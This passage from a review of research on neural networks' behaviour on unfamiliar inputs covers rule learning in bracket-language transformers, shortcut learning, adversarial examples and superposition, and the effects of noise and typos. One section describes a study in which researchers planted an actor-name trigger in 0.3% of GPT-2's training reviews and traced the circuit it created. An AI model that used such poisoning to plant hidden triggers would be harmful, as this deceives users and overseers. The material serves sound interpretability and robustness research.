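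Li and colleagues take these clusters as evidence that models either follow a rule or don't, with little in between. Their figures for three-layer models don't fit this well. Of 90 such models, 20 rejected fewer than 10% of the test strings, 13 rejected at least 90%, and the other 57 fell in between. Many of these models evidently learned something that doesn't match either rule exactly.

The first-symbol cluster is the strangest result, because its rule doesn't fit the training data. Every properly nested string begins with "(", but so do half of the strings that should be labelled false. A model that looked only at the first symbol would get about 75% of the familiar strings right. These models got at least 99% right, so they must have used some other method on them.

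Li and colleagues hypothesize that these models contain a vestigial circuit, left over from early in training, when checking the first symbol was an easy way to do better than guessing. In their account, the model later learns to count and to suppress the old circuit, but only on strings like those in its training data. On unfamiliar strings, the old circuit still determines the answer.

Two observations support this. First, all 18 models had one layer and no weight decay, and they made up 60% of the models with those settings. Every one-layer model trained with weight decay followed the equal-count rule, as expected if weight decay removes circuits that no longer help. Second, many of the one-layer models that ended up with the equal-count rule seem to have passed through a first-symbol phase. Partway through training they rejected about 55% of the test strings, and at the checkpoints the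 researchers examined, models with that rejection rate almost always judged by the first symbol.

The researchers inferred the circuit from behaviour and didn't locate it in the weights. The behaviour also has a simpler explanation that involves no suppression. Suppose a model accepts a string only if the counts are equal and the first symbol is "(". It will label every familiar string correctly, because the counts alone determine their labels. All the test strings have equal counts, so the first symbol determines theirs. The first-symbol check would still be a leftover in the sense that it makes no difference to familiar strings, and weight decay would still tend to remove it. Finding the part of the model that reads the first symbol and ablating it on familiar strings could help to distinguish the two explanations. If the model normally suppresses that part, then once the part is gone,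 the model's answers shouldn't depend on how the suppression works, and the suppressing signal should be visible in the activations.

Researchers have also found leftovers from early training elsewhere. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of neurons that respond to a single output class. Studying these neurons seemed a promising way to understand networks, but researchers found that the neurons harmed performance and later traced them to an early stage of training.

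### Depth, weight decay and chance

Depth strongly affected which rule a model learned. No one-layer model learned the nested rule, and two-layer models leaned towards it more than three-layer models did. A likely reason for the one-layer result is that a single attention layer can compare the two counts by averaging over the whole string, but the nested rule requires a running total at every position and then a check for negative totals, which two layers can do more naturally.

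Weight decay pushed one-layer and three-layer models towards the equal-count rule but two-layer models towards the nested rule. All 30 two-layer models with the strongest weight decay learned the nested rule. If weight decay favours simple solutions, the simplest solution must differ between a two-layer and a three-layer model. It is therefore hard to predict from simplicity bias which rule a network will learn without a measure of simplicity that takes the architecture into account. Li and colleagues also trained LSTMs, an older type of network that processes a string one symbol at a time, and all of them rejected more than 60% of the test strings.

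Changing only the random starting weights or only the random order of the training data also often changed the share of strings a model rejected by ten percentage points or more, and in the most extreme case by more than 90. Two models with the same design, data and accuracy on familiar strings can therefore treat unfamiliar strings in opposite ways.

### Predicting the rule from familiar strings

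Accuracy on familiar strings doesn't show which rule a model has learned, so Li and colleagues looked for signs of the rule inside the models. For each token, an attention head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, and these weights determine how much information the head copies from each. The researchers examined the weights at the end-of-string marker, where the model produces its answer.

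They call a head hierarchical if its weights separate brackets where the running total is negative from those where it isn't. The head must give every bracket in one group more weight than every bracket in the other, in at least 80% of the strings that contain both groups. Most of these heads fall into two types. A violation-detecting head always gives more weight to brackets where the total is negative. A sign-matching head favours those brackets when the total at the final bracket is negative, and the other brackets when it isn't. In "))((", the total is negative at the first three brackets and zero at the last, so a violation-detecting head would favour the first three and a sign-matching head would favour the last.

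Models that had a hierarchical head on familiar strings usually followed the nested rule on unfamiliar ones, but many models without one did too. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected more than half of the test strings. Only 68% of the models that rejected more than half had a hierarchical head.

A stricter test compared pairs of models that the researchers had not used to fit their predictors, where one model in each pair followed the nested rule and the other didn't. The hierarchical-head criterion ranked the right model higher in about 85% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. A predictor based only on the models' depth, number of heads and weight decay did better, at 95%. But attention patterns were more useful than these settings when the models came from a combination of depth and weight decay that was not used to fit the predictors.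 In that case, the hierarchical-head criterion reached 73% and the settings-based predictor only 54%.

A predictor based on general attention statistics, such as the largest weight and the average position of the weights, did slightly better than the hierarchical-head criterion in both tests, with 88% and 75%, although these statistics are defined without reference to nesting. The experiment therefore shows that a model's internals contain information about its behaviour on unfamiliar strings, but it gives less support to the idea that one must interpret the internals to use that information.

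### Heads that work against the rule

The correlation may arise because hierarchical heads find violations of the nested rule and the model then rejects the string. Li and colleagues tested this with an ablation that made every head spread its attention weight evenly over all earlier tokens. This erases any pattern in the attention but leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

Models with heads that detected violations in the test strings then rejected fewer of those strings, as the explanation predicts. Models whose heads were sign-matching on the test strings rejected more. Sign-matching heads are thus more common in models that follow the nested rule, even though they interfere with it. The researchers found the same pattern when they ablated one head at a time and when they replaced each head's weights with its average pattern. They suggest that sign-matching heads are a side effect of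 learning the nested rule or malfunction on unfamiliar strings. They don't think these heads are leftovers, because weight decay made them more common.

The result depends on sorting heads by their behaviour on the test strings. When the researchers instead sorted them by their behaviour on familiar strings, the only information available for a prediction, ablating either type tended to reduce rejections. The results differ partly because some heads change their behaviour. About 23% of the heads that were hierarchical on familiar strings stopped being hierarchical on the test strings, and a quarter of the sign-matching heads switched to favouring violations. A description of a head that is accurate for familiar strings may therefore be wrong for the inputs on which the rules disagree.

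Ablation results on familiar strings also carried over poorly to test strings. Erasing the attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but it often greatly changed the answers to test strings. The correlation between the two effects was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect. Li and colleagues suggest that other parts of the model can compensate on familiar strings but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones. This leaves open whether a pattern that predicts behaviour without causing it helps us understand the model.

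In a second experiment, the researchers trained 79 larger transformers, each with about 19 million parameters, to turn English statements into questions. The training sentences fitted two rules, one that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front and one that moves the main auxiliary. The rules differ on "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", which should become "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" Fifty-nine of the models had an attention head that concentrated on the main auxiliary in familiar sentences. The reported figures imply that about 76% of these 59 models moved the main auxiliary in unfamiliar sentences, compared with about 40% of the other 20. All 79 models differed essentially only in their random seeds, so their settings can't explain the gap. Ablating the heads changed the results by less than one percentage point, so the heads neither supported nor opposed the main-auxiliary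 rule. Li and colleagues therefore present the earlier heads that oppose the nested rule as proof that such cases exist, not as a general finding.

### Shortcuts in larger and more practical models

The bracket experiment relied on conditions that rarely hold for large models. The researchers knew both rules in advance, could generate strings on which the rules differ, and could compare hundreds of models. A developer usually has one large model and no list of the rules it might have learned. Li and colleagues also expect that in larger models, single heads will matter less and differences between random seeds will shrink but not disappear.

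This problem does occur in practice. In *Anatomy of a Failure*, Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers to find tumours in prostate tissue. One group of classifiers used ordinary colour pictures of stained tissue, and another used infrared pictures of the same tissue, which contain more chemical information. The infrared classifiers were less accurate, at 76% against 84%. When the researchers removed all spatial detail from the pictures and retrained the classifiers, accuracy fell by more than 20% for stained tissue but by less than 0.5% for infrared. The infrared classifiers had learned a rule based on the overall spectrum and made almost no use of the tissue's structure. The infrared pictures did contain the structural information, because a classifier trained on stained-looking pictures that another network had generated from them reached 83%. Oh and colleagues attribute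 the failure to simplicity bias, and note that 76% would have looked acceptable without the comparison.

Language models can pick up shortcuts from sentence structure. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) finetuned OLMo-2 models on facts from several subject areas, with each area always written in its own grammatical pattern. The model with 13 billion parameters completed 94% of the facts correctly in the usual pattern but only 40% in a pattern from another area. Models with 1 and 7 billion parameters showed similar drops. Replacing key words with their opposites while keeping the pattern still left accuracy at 93%. The paper also reports that a model answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", but this example is less typical, because with random words in the usual pattern the three models gave the expected answer only 13% to 24% of the time.

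Shaib and colleagues' evidence about commercial models is weaker. GPT-4o judged the sentiment of short texts with 69% accuracy on prompt patterns classed as familiar and 36% on those classed as unfamiliar. They acknowledge that they don't know whether GPT-4o trained on these data. They also classed a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly with it, so the sorting probably accounts for some of the gap.

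Researchers can sometimes trace a known shortcut to particular parts of a pretrained model. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They inserted one actor's name into some of the positive training reviews and another's into some of the negative ones. The altered reviews made up only 0.3% of the training set, but inserting the name associated with the opposite label into a test review lowered accuracy by an average of 33 percentage points.

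Eshuijs and colleagues then replaced the activations for an actor's name with those for a neutral name, one component at a time, to see which changes affected the answer. They found that early MLP layers retrieve information about the name and that a few attention heads in later layers use it to push the answer toward one label. Copying only this circuit's activations into runs on reviews with a neutral name reproduced 57% of the misleading name's effect on positive reviews. Switching off the heads cut the average loss of accuracy from 30 points to 6 and changed accuracy on unaltered reviews by less than one point. This is a more complete causal account than Li and colleagues could give for their heads, but the researchers had planted the shortcut themselves.

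Without such knowledge, an explanation can be as underspecified as the model. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) discusses a translation model that might choose gender based on either a direct representation of gender or professions that serve as a proxy for it. Both interpretations can be reproducible, but they predict different behavior on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, so only tests on such inputs can show which one should guide an attempt to fix the model.

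A study of chest X-rays illustrates the risk of assuming that an attention pattern reveals a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues described a pneumonia classifier that recognised hospitals from marks on the scans and relied on how common pneumonia was at each one. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, looked for the mechanism behind this type of error. In 62% of 200 X-rays, one attention head in an image transformer favoured the corner where hospitals stamp text, rather than the lungs. Erasing the text shifted some of the head's attention to the lungs. But ablating the corresponding head in a diagnostic model changed only 5% of its diagnoses, and X-rays on which the head favoured the corner were no more affected than the others. Ablating three suspect heads together changed 10%, again with no greater effect on those X-rays.

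Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the model must also store the information about the text in other heads. This is possible, since Li and colleagues' results show that backup parts can hide a head's importance. However, the diagnostic model may not use the text. The researchers first found the head in a model trained on everyday photographs, which had no opportunity to learn a link between hospital labels and disease, so the head may just respond to high contrast. A more direct test would be to erase the text and check whether the diagnoses change, as well as the attention.

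## Images altered by perturbations too small to see

The networks in the bracket experiment failed on strings that anyone could tell apart from the training strings, but a classifier can also get a picture right and then fail on a copy with changes too small to see. An input that someone has altered slightly to make a network answer wrongly is called an adversarial example. Tests on CIFAR-10 commonly let each colour value change by at most 8 steps on its scale of 0 to 255, or about 3%. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports a classifier whose accuracy fell from 94.1% on unaltered pictures to 0.7% under attacks within this limit.

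### Ordinary pictures moved in unusual directions

Such a picture is out-of-distribution (OOD) because the perturbation moves it in a direction in which natural pictures hardly vary. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimated how many dimensions the pictures in one category use. One of their measures is the participation ratio:

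d = (Σⱼ λⱼ)² / Σⱼ λⱼ²

Here λⱼ is the variance of the pictures along direction j. If the variance is the same in 20 directions and zero in the rest, d is 20. For natural pictures in a CIFAR-10 category, d was about 10, and another measure gave about 20.

The researchers then sampled images that a standard classifier assigned to a category with more than 90% confidence, whatever they looked like to people. These had a participation ratio of about 3,060. The samples started as random noise, which already varies in every direction, so the figure mainly shows that almost any starting point is close to some image the classifier labels "cat". A picture of a dog is therefore likely to be close to one too. Across 18 networks, those whose categories had fewer dimensions resisted perturbations better, although this correlation doesn't show which property caused the other.

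Natural pictures can have a low participation ratio, d, and still vary slightly in the remaining directions. If the variance were 1 in 20 directions and 0.0001 in each of the other 3,052, d would be only 20.6. The small variations could carry information about the category.

Changing a picture's pixels in an unusual direction isn't enough to cause an error. When Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) added random noise to pictures that a large image model had classified correctly, the model still got 98% of them right (*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*). An explanation of the errors has to show why a network responds so strongly to changes in a few particular directions.

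### How small overlaps add up

One candidate is superposition, in which feature directions overlap because a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, with every direction of length 1, the reading for feature j is

readingⱼ = aⱼ + Σᵢ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all i other than j

The sum is the interference. On ordinary inputs it is usually small enough for the network to remove by subtracting a constant and setting negative results to zero.

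Suppose that a feature for cats has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 100 features that have nothing to do with cats. A perturbation nudges each of the 100 up by 0.05. Each nudge adds only 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 to the cat reading, but together they add

100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5

Nudging the cat feature itself by 0.05 would have added only 0.05 to the reading. Random nudges of the same size would mostly cancel, typically shifting the reading by about √100 × 0.005 = 0.05. If the network subtracts 0.2 to remove interference, it erases the random shift but leaves 0.3 of the coordinated one. The next layer receives this false cat signal along with any others, and overlaps in that layer can enlarge the error.

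This would explain why adversarial perturbations look like noise, since they combine many unrelated changes. It also fits Kang and colleagues' finding that adversarial perturbations made activations grow, while most other unfamiliar inputs made them shrink.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed this idea in *Toy Models of Superposition*. In a small network without superposition, the output for one feature depends on the inputs with weights (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition, the weights are more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), and each ε gives an irrelevant input some influence. More training data wouldn't necessarily remove these weights, because superposition can be the best solution even with unlimited data. In their experiments, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. They hesitated to say how much of the problem in practical networks this explains.

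### Interventions in toy networks

Gorton and Lewis (2025) go further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, offering four lines of evidence that superposition is a major cause of adversarial examples and perhaps the main one. One is a theoretical argument that interference can explain six facts about adversarial examples, including their noisy appearance and the loss of accuracy that comes with making a network robust, or resistant to them. Most of these facts were known beforehand and have other explanations, so the experimental evidence matters more.

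Two of the experiments use toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them:

h = Wx, x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each feature that the network stores has a weight vector of length about 1, so the sum of the squared weights divided by 20, the number of dimensions, gives the number of features per dimension. A network that stores 40 features has 2 per dimension, and any value above 1 requires superposition.

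Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition by changing how often each feature appeared in the data. Rare features seldom appear together, so networks trained on rarer features store more of them. Across 30 networks, whose features were present 10% to 100% of the time, vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension. The correlation was about 0.99 in the kind of test Elhage and colleagues had used. Under a more general attack, vulnerability still rose overall but dipped markedly at one point, where the networks arranged their features in opposite pairs. Gorton and Lewis don't explain the dip, but a possible reason is that each feature in such a pair overlaps with only one other, so there are no small overlaps to add up.

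Changing how often features appear also changes the inputs on which the networks are tested, so the intervention doesn't vary superposition alone. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in inputs should make networks with more superposition look less vulnerable, since fewer of their units are active.

They also tested the reverse direction with adversarial training, which teaches a network to give the right answer on perturbed inputs as well as ordinary ones. This reduced the number of features per dimension. In two networks they compared in detail, the average overlap between features was about twice as large without adversarial training as with it. But many of the adversarially trained networks were more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features evidently matters as well as their number.

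### Conflicting results from image classifiers

The fourth line of evidence, from the standard image classifier ResNet18, is weaker because Gorton and Lewis could not set the amount of superposition in a real network. They could only vary robustness and look for a change in superposition. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the activations of versions of ResNet18 that other researchers had trained on ImageNet to resist perturbations of different sizes. With the same number of active codes, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately.

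Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, because an SAE should separate features more easily when there are fewer of them and they overlap less. They could think of no other explanation, but the robust networks' activations might vary in fewer dimensions, which would make them easier to reconstruct even if the features overlapped as much as before. Adversarial training also changes many things about a network at once, so the result can't show that reduced superposition made these networks robust.

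They also counted active SAE features. In the last stage of ResNet18, ordinary pictures activated 126 features on average, while pictures altered by a strong attack activated 351. A weaker attack raised the number only to 128. Interference should produce this extra activity, but an SAE may also need more features to represent any activations unlike those it was trained on.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, obtained results that conflict with a general link between robustness and reduced superposition. They calculated the number of effective features from SAE codes as

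F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is feature i's share of the total activation. Ten equally active features give F = 10, and if one feature accounts for nearly all the activation, F is close to 1. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives their measure of superposition.

Adversarial training raised F in some networks and lowered it in others, whereas it should always lower F if robustness required less superposition. In small networks trained to distinguish two classes, F rose to as much as twice its original value. With ten classes, it fell by up to 60%. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, F fell by up to half in early layers and rose as much as fourfold in deep ones. Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity gains features that help it resist attacks, while one whose task already strains its capacity loses features.

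This may partly reconcile the two papers. Gorton and Lewis's networks were trained on ImageNet, which is much harder than CIFAR-10 and so more likely to strain the capacity of a network of that size. But both measures depend on the quality of the SAEs, and neither directly measures how much the network's own features overlap.

### Why an attack on one network can fool another

Stevinson and colleagues designed a task in which they could calculate the overlaps exactly. Each input contained a group of numbers for every class, and the correct class was the one whose numbers had the largest total. The network had to pass this information through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. They could recalculate the totals after a perturbation, so they could be certain the correct answer hadn't changed.

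Their theory predicts which inputs a perturbation will exploit. Suppose a layer has two dimensions, and class 1 has the direction (1, 0) and class 2 has (0, 1). An attacker changes the answer from 1 to 2 by pushing the activations along (−1, 1). If class 3 has the direction (1, 1)/√2, its overlap with that push is zero, so its inputs don't help the attacker. If it has the direction (1, −1)/√2, the overlap is −√2, so lowering the evidence for class 3 helps turn a 1 into a 2.

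The attacks found perturbations close to the predicted directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. This agreement is partly a result of the setup, because the network was linear and the attacks followed its gradient. A better test was to remove the superposition by giving the layer as many dimensions as classes, and then none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. When the layer was fixed at two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% with two classes to 11.1% with eight. Superposition is therefore sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but Stevinson and colleagues don't claim that it is necessary.

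The same theory offers an explanation of transfer, the tendency of a perturbation designed for one network to fool another. The most effective perturbation depends on the angles between feature directions, so two networks with the same angles have the same weaknesses, even if one arrangement is a rotated copy of the other. Stevinson and colleagues influenced these angles by varying the correlations between inputs in the training data. With uncorrelated inputs, networks with different random starting weights arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs were correlated in pairs, 33% did. When the correlations fixed the order of all the classes, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% of attacks transferred.

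Results for image classifiers were more mixed. The researchers trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output and examined how attacks affected classes other than the original and the target. For instance, an attack that changed a classification from truck to car also suppressed "horse" and strengthened "ship". They then compared these side effects with those predicted from overlaps between class directions.

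| Dimensions in the narrow layer | Correlation with predicted side effects | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The overlaps predicted the side effects very well with two dimensions, but predicted little with ten, one for each class. The network with ten was just as vulnerable, so overlap between classes at the output can't be the main reason the wider networks failed. The cause might be overlaps between features in earlier layers, or something else.

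### Fragile patterns that are real

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue for a different cause in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, which is that natural pictures contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that help to predict the category. A classifier trained only for accuracy will use any pattern that helps. The paper labels two classes y = 1 and y = −1, and calls a feature f useful if the average of y·f(x) over pictures x is above zero. The feature is robust if this average stays above zero when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every picture. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust, and an attacker can reverse it without visibly changing the picture.

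Their main experiment used training pictures with labels that looked wrong. They perturbed each picture so that a standard classifier assigned it to another category, then gave it that category as its label. A picture that still looked like a dog might now have the label "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. On CIFAR-10, the network was right 63.3% of the time when they chose the new categories at random, compared with 10% for guessing.

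In a harder version, each category changed to a single other category, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still scored 43.7%. If the perturbations had exploited only quirks of the original classifier, the new network should have learned nothing from them that helped with ordinary pictures. Crawford and colleagues repeated both versions and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

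Ilyas and colleagues also made a training set that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on this set produced a fairly robust classifier. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, its accuracy under perturbations of at most 3 steps on the colour scale was 42.2%, compared with 3.7% after training on the original pictures. At 8 steps its accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% after full adversarial training.

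In this account, the network's response to a fragile pattern is reasonable, because the pattern does indicate a category in natural pictures. The unfamiliar part is the combination of patterns, such as the faint patterns of a cat with the visible shape of a dog. This account is compatible with Salvatore and colleagues' low dimension counts, since very faint patterns add almost nothing to the participation ratio.

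Either account could explain why perturbations transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data could share fragile patterns, overlapping directions or both. The experiment with apparently wrong labels is harder to explain by superposition. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful computations, from which a new network can learn, but they don't test this.

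Each account may explain only some cases, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples can have other causes. Crawford and colleagues found evidence of both kinds of adversarial example. They trained four more copies of a classifier from different random starting weights and checked whether perturbations designed for the original also affected the copies. A perturbation should affect the copies if it exploits a pattern in the data, but not if it exploits a flaw in a single network. When perturbations were limited to 1 step on the colour scale, about 64% of successful attacks hardly affected the copies. With a limit of 8 steps, only 0.2% did.

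The flaws specific to one network were also easy to disturb. Random crops, flips and similar changes restored the correct answer for about 86% of perturbations designed not to transfer to other networks, whereas ordinary perturbations kept their effect about 95% of the time after the same changes. When Crawford and colleagues trained new networks on the non-transferring perturbations, accuracy on ordinary pictures was close to chance. Interference could produce perturbations that transfer or ones that don't, depending on whether the networks happen to share an arrangement of features.

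### Fewer fragile features, less superposition

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) combines the two accounts. Perturbations can easily reverse or imitate fragile features, so a network that must answer correctly under attack does better without those features. Once it drops them, it has fewer features to fit into the same number of dimensions, so superposition falls.

Elimadi tested this in the toy network that Gorton and Lewis used, with 100 features and 20 hidden units. Thirty strong features, with values of up to 6, represented robust features, and 70 weak ones, with values of at most 0.2, represented fragile features. At all four levels of sparsity tested, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features. At the two highest levels, where each feature was present 12% or 10% of the time, a network with ordinary training kept all 100.

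The experiment's settings made the exact match likely. At the highest sparsity, about three strong features are active at once, with values near 5.7, so the average input has a length of roughly 9. The attacks could change an input by a tenth of that, or about 0.9, which is more than four times the largest value of a weak feature. An attacker could therefore erase or fake any weak feature, so storing it would be of little use. The weak features also differ in an important way from the fragile features of Ilyas and colleagues, which help predict an input's category. The toy network has no categories to predict, because it only reconstructs its input. Elimadi acknowledges that the experiment is an approximation, and chose a range of sparsity in which adversarial training made a consistent difference.

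If the explanation is right, the ResNet18 result is weaker evidence that reducing superposition makes a network robust. Adversarial training might make the network robust by removing fragile features, and reduce superposition only as a side effect. Toy experiments that directly changed superposition show that it can also cause vulnerability by itself, but nobody has separated the two effects in a real classifier. The explanation also cannot be complete, because Bereska and colleagues found cases in which adversarial training increased the number of effective features.

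### What is untested in large models

The most direct experiment would be to reduce superposition in a large network without adversarial training and test whether the network becomes more robust. Bereska and colleagues suggest reducing superposition by changing the architecture. Another experiment would be to identify the features that a large network loses during adversarial training and check whether they are the fragile ones. Elimadi proposes doing this with sparse autoencoders.

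Both experiments require a reliable way to find features in the middle of a network, where features have no labels. Stevinson and colleagues made a preliminary attempt with SAEs on a large image model. They replaced the activations of successfully attacked pictures with the SAE's reconstructions, one layer at a time. Accuracy on these pictures rose from zero to only 1 or 2% at three of the layers and to 11% at the last one. The reconstructions had evidently kept most of what caused the errors, so analyzing the SAE features could in principle locate it.

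It is also unclear whether larger networks have less superposition. Stevinson and colleagues expect it to persist, because larger models also have more features to represent. Bereska and colleagues think very large models might no longer be limited by capacity. Language models have to share dimensions at the output, where Llama 3 8B, for example, chooses among more than 128,000 tokens using a vector of 4,096 numbers. But a user can change text only by whole characters or tokens, which rules out the many tiny adjustments that make these perturbations invisible in a picture.

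## Noise, scrambled inputs and misspelled text

Noise, scrambled word order and typos also cause models to make errors. These changes are cruder than adversarial perturbations and often happen by accident rather than through a deliberate search. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2025) propose in *From Noise to Narrative* that as an input loses structure, a transformer activates more features, many of them unrelated to the input, and bases its output on them.

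This hypothesis can explain the errors only if the extra features are really active in the model, correspond to nothing in the input and change the output. It is compatible with Kang and colleagues' finding that activations shrink on unfamiliar inputs, because the number of active features can rise while the activation vector gets shorter, provided its components along those features are small.

### Features learned from pure noise

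Suresh and colleagues first generated 1.3 million images in which every pixel was random and ran them through CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. They then trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for each of CLIP's 12 layers, using only the resulting activations. Each SAE had 49,152 codes for representing vectors of 768 numbers.

The researchers then ran 50,000 ImageNet photographs through CLIP to see what a sample of the features responded to. For each feature, they took the 16 photographs that activated it most and used CLIP to turn their labels into vectors. They called a feature pure if the average cosine similarity between these vectors was above 0.75. Many features were pure by this measure. At layer 6, one responded to furry dogs and another to cheeseburgers, and at layer 12 one responded to elephants. Features in the first few layers mostly responded to textures and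 repeated patterns.

In a stricter test, the researchers steered CLIP by adding a feature's direction to its activations for 32 neutral photographs that didn't normally activate the feature. They called the feature steerable only if CLIP's label changed to the feature's own label for all 32. Fewer features passed, mostly in the early and middle layers.

These results show that some directions learned from noise are also meaningful for real photographs, but not that CLIP treats noise as a picture of a dog. Noise and photographs pass through the same weights, which may push both along some of the same directions. The researchers also tried a range of steering strengths to find one that worked, and it may have been far above anything noise produces. Both tests need a baseline, such as the share of random directions that would pass. Baselines matter because *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*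 (2026) found that SAEs with some components frozen at random values matched fully trained ones on standard measures of quality.

Suresh and colleagues also trained a second set of SAEs on noise, starting from different random weights. The two sets shared 35% of their features in the first three layers, 14% at layers 5 and 6, and 25% in deeper layers. The researchers interpret the dip as "conceptual wandering", in which the middle layers explore many possible meanings. It could also mean that the activations in those layers don't determine a unique set of features, so each SAE learns a different set.

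### Scrambled pictures and text

In a second experiment, the researchers trained SAEs on ordinary pictures and text, then counted active features as they scrambled the input. They cut photographs into squares and shuffled them, and did the same with blocks of words. The text model was Pythia-160m, a small language model with 12 layers. Its average number of active features changed as follows:

| Layer | Ordinary text | Shuffled blocks of 30 words | Shuffled blocks of 6 words | Shuffled single words |
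|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.3 | 12.9 | 12.7 | 13.1 |
| 6 | 32.0 | 33.0 | 33.9 | 43.7 |
| 9 | 67.6 | 71.4 | 91.5 | 149.0 |
| 11 | 31.6 | 34.2 | 49.6 | 85.7 |
| 12 | 11.0 | 10.4 | 10.9 | 14.9 |

Shuffling single words added 81 features at layer 9, more than doubling the count. Finer shuffling had a larger effect, as the hypothesis predicts. The first three layers hardly changed. Layer 9 is three quarters of the way through the model, and the largest proportional increase was at layer 11, although Suresh and colleagues describe the increase as a peak in the middle layers.

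The evidence from pictures is much weaker. The largest increase, at layer 6, was only 4%, from 966 features to 1,004. At layer 7, the count rose by less than one. These SAEs also weren't really sparse. CLIP's vectors contain 768 numbers, so 768 independent directions are enough to rebuild any of them exactly. An SAE that uses more than 900 has hardly separated the activations into distinct concepts. The researchers set λ, the penalty on the codes, to only 10⁻⁸ at layer 6.

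Even so, the layer 6 count carried some information about errors. A classifier using only this count ranked a photograph CLIP had mislabelled above a correctly labelled one in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. For shuffled photographs, the figure was 61%.

### Predicting and reducing unfaithful summaries

Suresh and colleagues tested whether features could predict hallucination. They had Gemma 2B-IT, a small language model from Google, summarise 1,006 articles, and another model scored each summary from 0 (faithful to the article) to 1 (hallucinated). They then tried to predict each score from the features the article had activated in Gemma, using a regression that compresses the features into four combinations. Predictions from layer 11 accounted for 27% of the variation in scores on new articles and placed 73% of summaries on the correct side of the median score. Features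 at layer 18, the model's last, predicted the scores no better than chance.

This shows that features of the prompt carry information about errors in the summary, but it doesn't test the hypothesis directly. The articles were intact, and the regression used the strength of particular features, not the number of active ones. Some articles are harder to summarise, perhaps because they are long or mention many people, and the features may reflect this. A regression on length and topic alone would show how much the features add.

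The researchers also tried to reduce hallucination by setting the ten most predictive features at layer 11 to zero. Among the 252 most hallucinated summaries, the average hallucination score fell from 0.91 to 0.72. One original summary said that a review of care for older people in Wales would finish by the end of 2023, which the article didn't mention. With the features suppressed, the model wrote one sentence about the subject of the review and the official behind it. That summary is safer partly because it makes fewer claims. But in another case, suppression replaced a vague moral with a detailed account of a boy's illness, so making fewer claims can't explain every improvement.

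The average is hard to interpret because it covers only the worst quarter of summaries, and almost any change that leads the model to write something different is likely to lower it. Suppressing ten random features for the same articles would show how much of the drop comes from this selection.

### Typing errors

To study misspelled text, Suresh and colleagues (2026) trained a small version of GPT-2 on the typo-free TinyStories collection. The model read one character at a time, so a typo couldn't change how a word was split into tokens. Each typo swapped two neighbouring letters, replaced a letter with one from a nearby key or changed the capitalisation. The number of different features active across a passage rose almost in proportion to the share of misspelled words. When every word contained a typo, the count at layer 6 was nearly 30% higher than for clean text.

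The researchers call most of the extra features spurious because they are absent when the model reads the clean version. But the misspelled version is different text, and a feature for capital letters or for an unusual sequence of letters might describe it accurately. Counting the extra features doesn't separate these from features unrelated to the input.

Adding typos to 5% of the words in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 66.7% to 51.0%. In tests in August 2025, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini fell from 82.1% to 74.9% and that of its GPT-5-thinking-nano from 91.3% to 86.5%. Most of GPT-5-thinking-nano's written reasoning suggested that it had detected the typos. The number of active features in Llama rose along with the errors. Outsiders can't examine the internals of the two OpenAI models, so those results show only that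 typos cause errors in them too.

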